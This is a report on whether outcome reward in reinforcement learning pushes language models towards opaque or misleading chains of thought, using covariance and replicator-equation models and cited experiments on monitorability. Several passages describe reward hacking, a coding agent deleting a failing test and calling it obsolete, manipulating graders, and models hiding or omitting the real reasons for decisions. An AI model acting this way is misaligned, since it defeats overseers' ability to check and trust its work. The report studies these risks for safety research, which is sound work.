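# Does outcome reward favour opaque strategies or only permit them?

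## The argument that outcome reward leads to opacity, and three things it can mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now rely on it heavily. The score is often an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on the end result, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the key or a program passes its tests.

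A long-standing argument in AI safety is that outcome reward leads to systems that use methods people can't follow, or that earn high scores by misleading the grader. The usual reply is that a score that doesn't depend on the method gives bad methods no advantage over good ones. Both sides start from the fact that only the outcome is graded, but they draw opposite conclusions.

The disagreement matters in practice because developers oversee AI agents partly by reading what the agents write while they work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. How much of this weakening is due to outcome reward is a separate question, and the answer depends on exactly what the argument claims.

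### How training on outcomes works

The simplest recipe for training with outcome reward comes from a DeepMind experiment on primary-school word problems (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*). A language model wrote 96 full solutions to each problem. A program compared the last number in each solution with the right answer, without checking the working, and discarded the solutions that didn't match. The team then trained the model on the remaining solutions, which made it more likely to write similar text, and repeated the cycle.

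Many newer methods replace this keep-or-discard rule with a graded one. Let *c* be everything the model writes before its final answer, *a* the final answer and *r* the reward. The update pushes the log-probability of the whole attempt, *c* and *a* together, up or down with a strength proportional to *r* − *b*, where *b* is the average reward over attempts at the same problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and the model gets four out of ten attempts right. The average is 0.4, so each right attempt gets a push of +0.6 and each wrong one a push of −0.4. If two of the right attempts are clean derivations and the other two are muddled and reach the correct number by luck, all four get the same +0.6.

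An outcome reward depends only on the answer, *r* = *f*(*a*). A process reward also depends on the steps, *r* = *f*(*c*, *a*), so someone has to judge them. Uesato and colleagues had human annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution in a set, and trained a reward model to predict those marks. The problem-solving model then built new solutions one step at a time, each time keeping the step that the reward model scored highest out of 96 candidates, and the team trained it on the results.

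Judging steps takes a lot of human work. By the team's count, outcome training needs one to four tokens (word fragments) of human-supplied answer per problem, while training on full worked solutions needs hundreds. For some tasks, such as designing a chip layout, judging each step also takes detailed expert knowledge, even though a computer can measure the finished layout's power consumption and area.

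An example from the same experiment shows the kind of working that outcome reward can let through. A model trained only on final answers had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then writes that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", doubles the 6, and answers 12. The answer is right and earns full marks, even though the quoted sentence makes no sense. The researchers chose this example because its working was bad, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

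Tyrion's muddled arithmetic is a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 system in September 2024, learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare this text to the network's activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output. Training usually scores neither directly, and shapes both only through what they contribute to the answer. The text differs in that people can read it. It also serves as the model's working memory. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, a long enough sequence of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through the written text.

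### Where the argument comes from

The worry that outcome reward leads to opacity predates reasoning models. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, published the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. The essay places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise each reasoning step. At the other, an optimiser tunes the whole system to produce good final results. They credited nearly all of the ideas to others, mainly Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Jon Uesato, a lead author of the word-problem experiments that DeepMind published later that year.

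They made two arguments against rewarding outcomes, one of which concerned cheating. Nobody can fully specify a long-term objective, so developers use proxies that don't fully distinguish between things seeming good and things being good. A capable enough system will then raise its score by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier than achieving the objective.

The other argument was that training for reward can change what a system's components mean. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has a component that looks like a model of the world, in that it takes a state and a move and returns the next state. But training tuned all the components together for reward, so those "states" need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Even components that are well understood at the start can become opaque, because end-to-end training, in the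 words of the Ought essay, "messes with the meaning of the components". The essay predicted that developers would do it anyway, since it nearly always improves whichever metric they are tracking. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) likewise lists commercial pressure among the things that could end the ability to monitor AI reasoning.

When o1 appeared, Demski (2024) extended the worry to the chain of thought in *o1 is a bad idea*. When an older model such as GPT-4 is asked to reason step by step, it is fair to assume that the text helps through its ordinary meaning, because nobody trained the model to prompt itself cleverly. The training of o1, by contrast, "rewards any pattern which results in better answers". Such patterns include better reasoning, odd phrases that happen to nudge the network in a useful direction and, in principle, a new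 internal language. Demski quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's quip that you can tell the reinforcement learning is done properly when the models stop speaking English in their chains of thought.

Readers of the post disagreed about that last step. One expected that a language a model invents for mathematics would stay intelligible, because automatic checking of the mathematics would constrain it. Another replied by citing Shinichi Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which is written in recognisably mathematical English but is not very intelligible.

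Process reward, the remedy proposed in 2022, also has problems. Each written step is itself the outcome of computation inside the network. Nobody scores that computation, and Uesato and colleagues warn that most of the reasoning may happen there. A model can also persuade whoever grades the steps with either a clear explanation or a misleading one. And if a step earns reward only when an overseer can see beforehand why it is a good idea, training will never reinforce good steps whose merits the overseer misses. That could be a serious drawback in a system people want because it finds things they don't.

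In 2022 the lack of supervision over a model's reasoning had looked like the danger. By 2025 much of the field saw it as a safeguard, at least for the time being. Korbak and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regard the ungraded chain of thought as an opportunity. Because it isn't scored, it may contain things that training teaches models to keep out of their final answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Grading the reasoning directly could stop these from appearing there.

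### The argument, step by step

Written out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this.

1. The reward depends only on the result.
2. Two strategies with equally good results therefore earn equal reward, even if people can follow one of them and not the other.
3. For many tasks, some high-scoring strategies are ones that people cannot follow, or ones that work on the judge and leave the task undone.
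4. Training moves a system towards strategies that score well, and among those towards the ones it can find most easily.
5. So training moves the system towards strategies that people cannot follow.

Premises 1 and 2 define outcome reward. Premise 3 says only that such strategies exist, which is hard to deny, and premise 4 is a fair rough description of reinforcement learning. But 5 does not follow from them. If "strategies that people cannot follow" is replaced with "strategies written in rhyme", the first four steps hold up about as well, because some correct solutions rhyme and the reward does not penalise rhyme. The conclusion would then be that reasoning models will end up writing in verse, which nobody expects.

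The argument is missing a premise between 4 and 5, which is that opaque strategies earn more reward than legible ones or are easier to find. Most of the disagreement is about this premise, which is needed to get from "the reward ignores means" to "training prefers opaque means". The early statements of the argument included it as a condition. Uesato and colleagues wrote that outcome-based training may find hard-to-understand strategies "if these strategies are the easiest way to achieve highly-rated outcomes". The Ought essay's passage about compromised sensors has an "if" in the same place. Without that condition, a claim about what training allows becomes a prediction about what it will do.

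The reward for a finished attempt ignores *c*, but the chance of reaching a good *a* depends on *c*, so outcome reward can still favour strategies that succeed more often. The reply that it is simply indifferent is therefore also too simple. Which strategies succeed more often is an empirical question. In maths, Uesato and colleagues expect outcome reward to favour sound working, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. They expect it to help less where bad behaviour increases the reward, as when manipulating users raises the satisfaction they report.

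### What "opaque" can mean

In this report, a strategy is legible if a human or AI overseer can follow how it works from what the system writes and does, and opaque if not. People who worry about opacity often have different failures in mind.

The text may be unreadable, for example if a model solves equations in a private code where "marigold" has come to mean "substitute back into the first line". Or the text may be readable but leave out the reason that mattered. A model screening loan applications might write three true sentences about income and debt but base its decision on the applicant's postcode. Or the stated reason may be false, as when a coding agent deletes a test because its program keeps failing it, then notes that the test was obsolete.

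A plan can also be too complex to check even when the system hides nothing. For example, an engineer can look up the position of every component in an optimised chip layout and still be unable to tell why the layout works, or whether it contains a flaw that the measurements miss.

The argument can also be about manipulation, where a strategy gets its reward by changing what the judge believes instead of doing the task. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant, trained to maximise user satisfaction, that gradually steers its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Manipulation often occurs alongside opacity, but it is a different property because it concerns how a strategy gets its reward. It also requires a misspecified reward, one given for something other than what the task asks. A manipulative strategy can be entirely legible to someone who reads the reasoning.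 Korbak and colleagues note that models exploiting flaws in their reward have written things like "Let's hack" in their chain of thought, which a judge who sees only the test results would miss.

This is why researchers measure monitorability. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines it more narrowly as "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions", and gives the potential to cause harm as an example. Under either definition, a model that writes gibberish could still be fairly monitorable if its actions revealed what it was doing.

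*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two scores for the text itself. "Legibility" measures whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and "coverage" measures whether the reasoning contains what a person would need to reach the same answer. The private code fails on legibility. The loan model's tidy paragraph would score well on legibility but badly on coverage, so a study that measures only legibility will miss the problem.

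### Permission, drift and selection

The sentence "outcome reward leads to opacity" can make at least three claims, and they predict different things about a training run.

The permission claim is that outcome reward does not penalise opaque strategies, so they may appear. It needs only premises 1 to 3, and Tyrion's face masks are enough to establish it. It also predicts very little. Legibility could fall, hold steady or even improve over the run, depending on the model's habits from earlier training and on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some solutions before others that score equally well. A model that stays perfectly readable therefore does not refute the claim.

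According to the drift claim, legibility decays because the reward does nothing to maintain it. Korbak and colleagues argue that earlier language models were trained almost entirely on text that people had written or rated, which kept the models close to ordinary language. Outcome training lacks that pressure, so scaling it up may leave little to keep the text readable. For drift to occur, the training updates must change how the model writes, and random changes must make readable text worse more often than they improve it. The drift claim predicts that legibility will decline further with more training, and that the decline can continue after scores stop improving. It also predicts that the decline doesn't help performance, so a model returned to plain English should do just as well.

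The selection claim, the strongest of the three, is that opaque strategies earn more reward on average than legible ones, so training makes them more common. If it is true, legibility should fall as reward rises, and restoring legibility should reduce performance. The effect should also vary by task and reverse where clear reasoning makes success more likely.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report in *CoT Monitoring* that as they scaled up reinforcement learning, their agents discovered "more complex and hard-to-detect hacks". They call the evidence anecdotal. It may reflect selection for opacity, but greater capability could also explain it. A more capable agent finds more complex ways of doing everything, including honest work, and some of its hacks will be harder to detect for that reason alone.

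Legibility would fall over training under either drift or selection, so the fall alone cannot distinguish them. A better test is to collect many attempts by the same model, at the same problem and the same point in training, and compare the rewards of those an overseer can follow with the rewards of those they can't. If the opaque attempts score higher, selection is operating. If the scores are the same and legibility still falls over the run, the better explanation is drift or an inductive bias towards opaque solutions. The answer need not be the same for every sense of opacity. One model could drift into private shorthand with no gain in reward, and also learn to flatter its graders because flattery earns more reward.

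## When a reward that ignores means still selects among them

Outcome reward gives equally good results equal scores, however the model reached them. But training updates the model based on the attempts it actually makes. If its unreadable attempts reach the right answer more often than its readable ones, unreadable attempts make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts than of all attempts, and the model learns from that skewed sample.

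Selection pressure therefore depends on both the reward and the strategies the model currently tries. The same answer key could push one model towards clearer working and another towards murkier working. It could even push a single model in both directions during one run, if its readable attempts are at first less often correct than its unreadable ones and later overtake them. A few lines of algebra give the direction and size of this pressure.

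### One round of training

Suppose a model has several strategies for a problem and uses strategy *i* in a share *p*ᵢ of its attempts. Let *R*ᵢ be the average reward that the strategy earns. Let *L*ᵢ be its legibility on a scale from 0 to 1, say the fraction of readers who can follow it. The averages over all attempts are

*R̄* = Σ *p*ᵢ*R*ᵢ and *L̄* = Σ *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ.

In the simplest model of training, each strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to its reward:

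*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ*R*ᵢ / *R̄*.

Dividing by *R̄* keeps the shares adding up to one. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) calls this update success conditioning. With a pass/fail reward, this means discarding the failures and imitating the rest, which is essentially what Uesato and colleagues did with their word problems.

The new average legibility is Σ *p*ᵢ′*L*ᵢ, or Σ *p*ᵢ*R*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / *R̄*. Subtracting the old average gives

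Δ*L̄* = (Σ *p*ᵢ*R*ᵢ*L*ᵢ − *R̄* *L̄*) / *R̄*.

The expression in brackets is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. It is positive when legible strategies tend to earn more than average and negative when they tend to earn less. So

Δ*L̄* = Cov(*R*, *L*) / *R̄*.

The derivation requires only that reward and legibility vary together across the model's attempts, not that the reward depend on legibility. With a pass/fail reward, the right-hand side is the average legibility of the successful attempts minus that of all attempts, so anyone with a training log and a way to score legibility can estimate it.

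*L* can stand for any other trait. If it measures rhyme, its covariance with reward is presumably close to zero. If *L* is the reward itself, the formula gives Var(*R*) / *R̄*, which is never negative, so average reward rises as long as the strategies earn different rewards. *L* could also record whether the text names the real reason for a decision. *Do models say what they learn?* tests this version in an experiment with a loan-approval model.

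### An example with numbers

Suppose 10 of every 100 attempts are opaque and the other 90 are legible. If both kinds succeed half the time, 5 opaque and 45 legible attempts succeed. Opaque attempts make up 5 of the 50 successes, which is still 10%, and that share stays the same however long training continues.

If the opaque attempts instead succeed 70% of the time, there are 7 opaque successes and 45 legible ones, so the opaque share after one round is 7 out of 52, or 13.5%. The formula gives the same result. Counting legible attempts as 1 and opaque ones as 0, the covariance is 0.45 − 0.52 × 0.9 = −0.018. Dividing by the average reward of 0.52 gives −0.035, so average legibility falls from 90% to 86.5%.

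These small changes compound. The odds of an opaque attempt start at 1 to 9, and each round multiplies them by 70/50 = 1.4. After ten rounds the odds have grown about 29-fold, and roughly three in four attempts are opaque.

| Success rate, opaque / legible | Opaque share at start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 51% / 50% | 10% | 10.2% | 10.9% | 11.9% |
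| 70% / 50% | 10% | 13.5% | 37.4% | 76.3% |
| 50% / 70% | 10% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The bottom row swaps the success rates, and the same reward now nearly eliminates opaque attempts. Someone who saw only that run might conclude that outcome reward encourages clarity.

A one-point advantage, as in the second row, would be hard to notice in an evaluation and has little effect in ten rounds, but it would bring opaque attempts to half of the total after about 111 rounds. Brun and Sun prove a more general version of this: when a single choice determines the reward, success conditioning converges quickly on the best strategy, but the time it takes grows without limit as the second-best strategy's reward approaches the best one's.

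They also prove that the process converges only to the best of the strategies the model already uses. Training multiplies each strategy's share, so a share of zero stays at zero. If a model never writes in a private code, this kind of training can't select the code, however well it would have worked.

### The same formula in biology

George Price published this result in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), Robertson had independently reached the covariance formula in 1966 while working on dairy farming. Here, attempts correspond to organisms, reward to number of offspring, and legibility to the trait.

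Price's equation has a further term. In the notation of Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, *w* is relative fitness (here *R*ᵢ / *R̄*), θ is the trait, and

Δθ̄ = Cov(*w*, θ) + E(*w*Δθ).

The covariance measures changes in how common each type is, and E(*w*Δθ) measures changes within types, as when a strategy stays equally common but the model writes it out more tersely each week. The drift claim concerns this second kind of change, which can reduce legibility even when there is no difference in reward.

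Frank stresses that the equation is a notational description of change, true of any process. It therefore can't be evidence that opaque strategies will win. Frank's earlier article, *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), adds that the equation in its most abstract form doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. The ten-round figures in the table also assume that the success rates stay constant. In a real run, both kinds of attempt would improve, perhaps at different speeds, and the covariance would have to be measured again.

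If the rounds become very small and very frequent, reweighting turns into a differential equation that game theorists know as the replicator equation. In its usual form it is

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*).

Multiplying the replicator equation by *L*ᵢ and summing over *i* gives d*L̄*/d*t* = Cov(*R*, *L*), the same covariance without the division by average reward. Under proportional reweighting, which includes that division, the opaque share grows as fast with success rates of 7% and 5% as with 70% and 50%, because the ratio is the same. Under the replicator equation, growth depends on the difference between the rates, so it is ten times slower on the harder problem. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, follows a replicator equation in the continuous-time limit that *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) analyses.

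The policy gradient, the family of updates used in most training of reasoning models, comes close to the replicator equation. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that mixes fixed strategies and learns only how often to use each. The model keeps an adjustable score for each strategy and converts the scores into shares. Gradient ascent changes each score at the rate *p*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*). A refined version, the natural gradient, yields the replicator equation exactly.

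Plain gradient ascent handicaps rare strategies because the share *p*ᵢ already appears in the change to the score. With two strategies and a fixed gap in success, cutting the better one's share from 10% to 1% makes its growth about nine times slower under the replicator equation and about eighty times slower under plain gradient ascent. An opaque strategy that starts out rare could be better than everything else the model does and still barely grow for most of a run. However, Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, given unlimited time, every strategy with less than the top reward dies out.

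### Where real training departs from the formula

So far, each strategy's probability could be adjusted separately. But a neural network stores all its strategies in the same parameters, so an update that makes one kind of text more likely on one problem also changes what the model writes on others. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that a closely related method reweights strategies exactly as above and reaches the best possible behaviour, but the proof excludes function approximation, and therefore neural networks.

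An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows what difference shared parameters can make. They gave a small open model, Gemma 4 E4B, multiple-choice science questions with a label, A or B, at the top. First they fine-tuned it on examples that taught it two habits. When it reasoned in English, it answered A questions and refused B questions, and when it reasoned in Chinese, it did the reverse. The model reasoned in Chinese on about 42% of B questions and 40% of A questions.

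The team then applied reinforcement learning to B questions only, rewarding a correct final letter and ignoring the language of the reasoning. On B questions Chinese rose to 97%, as the covariance predicts, since only the Chinese attempts were correct. But Chinese also rose to 95% on A questions, where it did worse and where there was no training. Accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%. If the model had controlled its language separately for each type of question, its behaviour on A questions would not have changed. A habit rewarded on one kind of task can evidently spread to tasks where it does harm, so the covariance measured on one task may not predict what happens to legibility on that task.

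Training recipes also rescale the reward. In a typical recipe, used by Yan and Hewitt (2026) in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the model makes eight attempts at each question, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average of the eight. Some recipes then divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If four of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, it gets about 2.6. This division can't change which kind of attempt gains on a single question, because all eight advantages are divided by the same number. But it can change which kind gains across a whole set of questions, because hard questions now count for more. Rescaling might therefore favour a strategy that is slightly better on hard questions and somewhat worse on easy ones, even if that strategy would lose under the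 plain reward.

Sample size also matters. If 10% of a model's attempts are opaque, about 43% of groups of eight will contain none, so they provide no comparison between opaque attempts and others. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The problem is worse for very rare strategies. Yan and Hewitt's longest runs lasted 800 steps, with 16 questions per step and eight attempts per question, so the model made about 100,000 attempts. A strategy that it would use once in a million attempts has roughly a one in ten chance of appearing at all.

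This is probably why models don't exploit every flaw that would increase their reward. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think many current models finish training without certain kinds of cheating that the reward would favour, because the models never tried it. On their account, a model's behaviour depends both on selection and on what they call implicit priors, such as habits left over from its earlier training on human text.

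The nearest thing to a direct test of a covariance formula against the training of an actual language model concerns a different trait, entropy, which measures how varied a model's outputs are. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives that under the natural gradient the change in entropy is approximately −η Cov(log-probability, advantage), where η is the step size. Variety therefore shrinks when the outputs the model already favours also earn the most. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared this covariance, and a version for the ordinary policy gradient, with the measured change in entropy during real training runs, and found generally weak correlations. The paper's hypothesis is that the correlations were weak because the theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent and the runs used a different optimiser.

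That is a poor result for forecasting legibility step by step. It may be weaker evidence about the long-run direction, since both quantities fluctuated a good deal between steps and that noise could mask a small, steady push. Still, the formula is best treated as a guide to which way outcome reward pushes legibility, not a way to calculate how far legibility will fall by the end of a run.

### Selection for opacity and selection of opaque strategies

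A negative covariance means that opaque attempts earn more, but not necessarily because they are opaque. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober introduced two terms for this difference, which he explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the cause.

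Sober's illustration, from a 1984 essay quoted by the blog Hodges' Model (2017), is a child's toy. It is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the disc above. Shaking the cylinder sorts the balls inside by size, with the smallest at the bottom. All the balls of one size are also the same colour, and the smallest are black. Sober writes, "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects." The toy selects for smallness because smaller balls fit through more of the holes. It also selects black balls, but their colour doesn't help them through.

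The covariance formula describes only selection *of*. It shows what follows from a given set of rewards, which makes it what Sober calls a consequence law. Explaining why opaque strategies earn more reward, if they do, requires what he calls a source law.

The selection claim has two versions. In the first, opacity itself earns reward. A private shorthand might let a model fit more reasoning into a limited number of words, or a judge might accept an argument because it is too convoluted to find fault with. In the second, opacity accompanies something else that earns reward. Long, intricate plans may solve more problems than short ones and also be harder to read, in which case training would favour them and the model's plans would become harder to read as a result.

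Comparing the rewards of opaque and legible attempts from the same model shows whether reward selects opaque strategies, but testing whether it selects them *for* their opacity requires an intervention. A researcher could rewrite the opaque reasoning in plain language, keeping the content unchanged, and have the model continue from the rewritten text to an answer. A fall in success from 70% to 50% would suggest that the opacity was contributing, while no change would show that it wasn't.

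The Chinese-reasoning experiment shows how this test can mislead. Chinese has no general advantage for answering science questions, and the team could have trained the opposite habits. But in that model the language does control the answer: when it reasons in English about a B question, it refuses 98% of the time. If its reasoning were translated into English, performance would probably collapse, so by a strict reading of Sober's definition there is selection for Chinese in this model. The dependence is shallow, though, since fine-tuning created it and more fine-tuning could presumably remove it. A fairer test would let the model practise with the plain version before measuring the drop in performance.

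Philosophers have also questioned whether the distinction is as clear as the toy makes it look. Lewens argues in *The natures of selection* that there is no principled way to decide which features of a population contribute to fitness. A similar problem could arise in a long chain of thought, where unreadability and useful content may be hard to separate even in principle. The narrower question for a developer is whether the model can write legibly and keep its success rate after a feasible amount of retraining.

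### Why the difference matters for remedies

In the earlier example, the model's opaque attempts succeed 70% of the time and its legible ones succeed 50% of the time. Suppose this is only because the opaque attempts always include a check of the working and the legible ones never do. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developers could teach the model to write its checks in plain language. If every legible attempt then includes a check, both kinds succeed 70% of the time and the opaque share stays at 10%. If only a third of the legible attempts include one, the opaque share still rises as training removes the unchecked attempts, but it levels off at 25% instead of heading towards 100%. In both cases the model ends up succeeding 70% of the time, as it would have if it had become fully opaque.

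If opacity itself is the source of the advantage, the same lesson doesn't help, because a legible attempt succeeds half the time whatever it contains. Developers could penalise opacity if they can detect it, but a penalty that lowers the average reward of opaque attempts from 0.7 to 0.6 only slows their spread, and 41% of attempts are opaque after ten rounds. A penalty of 0.2 holds the share steady, and a larger one shrinks it. The resulting model is legible but right only half the time, when it could have been right 70% of the time, and the pressure towards opacity returns as soon as someone drops the penalty to recover the lost accuracy. The only lasting fix is to change whatever gives opacity its advantage, such as a tight word limit or a judge who is easily confused.

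Developers can also use the covariance, because it depends on what the model tries, which they can partly control. Yan and Hewitt wanted a model to state in its reasoning what its reward actually favoured, while still scoring only its outputs. They first added a description of the reward to the prompt. Nearly every attempt then mentioned it, successes and failures alike, so mentioning it had no correlation with reward and training did nothing to encourage it. They then included the description for only half of the attempts at each question. Some attempts now discussed the reward and others didn't, and where the description helped the model score well, the attempts that discussed it tended to earn more.

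## What must be true for opaque strategies to be easier to find or better rewarded

Success rates are inputs to the covariance formula, so it doesn't explain why a model's opaque attempts would succeed more often than its legible ones. Opaque attempts might get better results, or they might need less text. Opacity could also spread without earning extra reward, if models find opaque strategies sooner or if there are far more of them. Each explanation requires something to be true of the task, the judge or the model. It may apply only to unreadable text, or only to readable text that leaves out the real reason.

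### Better results

A confusing argument has no advantage over a clear one when answers are checked against an answer key, but it might when a person grades a long proof, because confusion can hide mistakes. Suppose half of a model's proofs are wrong, and the grader catches 80% of the wrong ones when the writing is clear but only 40% when it is convoluted. If the grader also passes every correct proof, 60% of the clear proofs pass, compared with 80% of the convoluted ones.

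However, graders can reject work because they can't follow it. If this grader rejects 40% of the correct proofs that are convoluted, the pass rate for convoluted proofs drops to 60% and their advantage disappears. If it rejects more than that, clear proofs pass more often. A fallible judge therefore favours opacity only when it tends to accept work it can't follow, which experiments with human and model judges can test. Opacity also helps less when the model is more accurate. If 90% of its proofs are correct, the original lenient grader passes 92% of the clear ones and 96% of the convoluted ones.

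Opaque strategies could succeed more often even with a judge who is never wrong, if the best solutions are too complicated for people to follow. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI searches through sequences of actions for the building's devices and carries out the one whose predicted result looks best to a person watching on camera. People can understand some of these sequences, but many are far too complicated. An AI that searched only the understandable ones could never find a better plan than an AI that searched them all, and might well find a worse one.

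Complicated plans need not do better on average. Most are presumably bad, and the average is what matters early in training. In the long run, though, the best strategy the model uses comes to dominate, and it could be opaque.

People may also be able to understand a complicated plan with help. They can check a long proof one lemma at a time, and AI assistants can explain the hard parts. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this will always be enough, because training a network to make good predictions may take much less computation than getting the same knowledge in a form that people understand. They compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could plausibly take far more computation to train. If so, a developer with a fixed amount of computation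 would get better predictions by giving up the explanations.

### Savings on writing

A pure outcome reward doesn't depend on length, so shorthand gets more reward than plain English only if something else favours shorter text, such as a length penalty added to the reward or a cap on how much the model can write. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps, and each step takes 30 words in plain English or 10 in shorthand. With a cap of 1,000 words, attempts in plain English run out of room before reaching an answer, while attempts in shorthand finish in 400 words. With a cap of 2,000 words, both finish and shorthand has no advantage.

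A model would save the most tokens by writing out no reasoning and doing all the work inside the network. The main argument against this possibility is the design of the Transformer, which produces text one token at a time and passes information up through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Later positions can use what the layers computed at earlier positions, but information can get from a high layer back to a low one only through the written token, which the model reads again at the bottom of the stack. A calculation with more dependent steps than the stack can perform must therefore pass through the written text.

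*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument quantitative. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform between two points that a person could read. The same computation can be arranged in many ways, so the definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size. For the smallest Gemma 3 model the paper analyses, an open model from Google, the upper bound is 4370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text raises the bound by only 8 operations. Writing a token and reading it back, by contrast, gives the model another full pass through its layers. Designs that feed the network's internal state back in without turning it into words would remove this limit.

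The limit applies however the model was trained. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that replacing a model's chain of thought with anything that doesn't depend on its content lowers accuracy to a ceiling set by the task. The ceiling is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach, meaning a circuit whose number of successive steps doesn't grow with the length of the problem.

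They tested this on small Transformers. Each problem was a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60, and the model had to name the single rearrangement equivalent to the whole list. Models that wrote down the running result after each item solved every list, up to the longest at 128 items. Replacing the written results with filler or random tokens cut their accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give. Models that had also gone through reinforcement learning on the final answer alone scored 71% to 80% with their chains of thought and under 2% without them. Outcome reward had not taught these models to solve the problems without writing, and according to the theorem it could not do so for long enough lists.

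The theorem gives no specific length at which a chain becomes necessary. Without a chain, a two-layer model could keep track of about 8 rearrangements and an eight-layer model about 110, so a deeper network has less need for one. The theorem also doesn't require the chain to be readable. A model that wrote each running result in a private code would satisfy it just as well.

The case for readable chains therefore needs a second step, which Korbak and colleagues and Brown-Cohen and colleagues base on the "natural language prior". Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict human text, and it predicts best if it uses words with their usual meanings. When it later needs working memory, it can already write and read ordinary language, but would have to relearn both skills to use a new code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that reasoning training has so far shaped the chain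 of thought less than this earlier training did, but that this could change if developers scale up reasoning training a lot. They also cite proofs that a Transformer can undetectably hide information in ordinary-looking text, and expect that training a model to do so would eventually work.

In another experiment, He and colleagues shuffled the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of maths problems. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, while shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as deleting the chain. This is indirect evidence that the models find the answer by reading intact sentences, as a person would. But shuffling the tokens would ruin a private code too, so the result doesn't prove that the words have their usual meanings.

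The necessity argument is weakest for omitted reasons, because it covers only reasoning that is too long to fit inside the network, and the part an overseer most wants to see may be short. Deciding to delete a failing test or to mark down a loan applicant for their postcode takes very little serial computation. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud, which hard tasks create, from its propensity to do so, which is all an overseer can rely on for other tasks. They add that even on a hard task the chain of thought might contain only the innocent reasoning, and that it is unclear whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning.

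### What models try first

Training can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally, and a model fresh from pretraining on human text mostly writes things that people can read. Several studies suggest that outcome training doesn't take models far from this starting point. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews one in which Yue and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 tries at each maths problem. Problems that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning made up no more than 1% of two standard test sets. *What Outcome RL Buys* also notes that researchers disagree about what outcome training changes.

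Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove a related result for pass/fail rewards. Among all the ways of always succeeding that are open to a model, the training method they analyse converges to the one closest to where the model started. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) ln[*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)],

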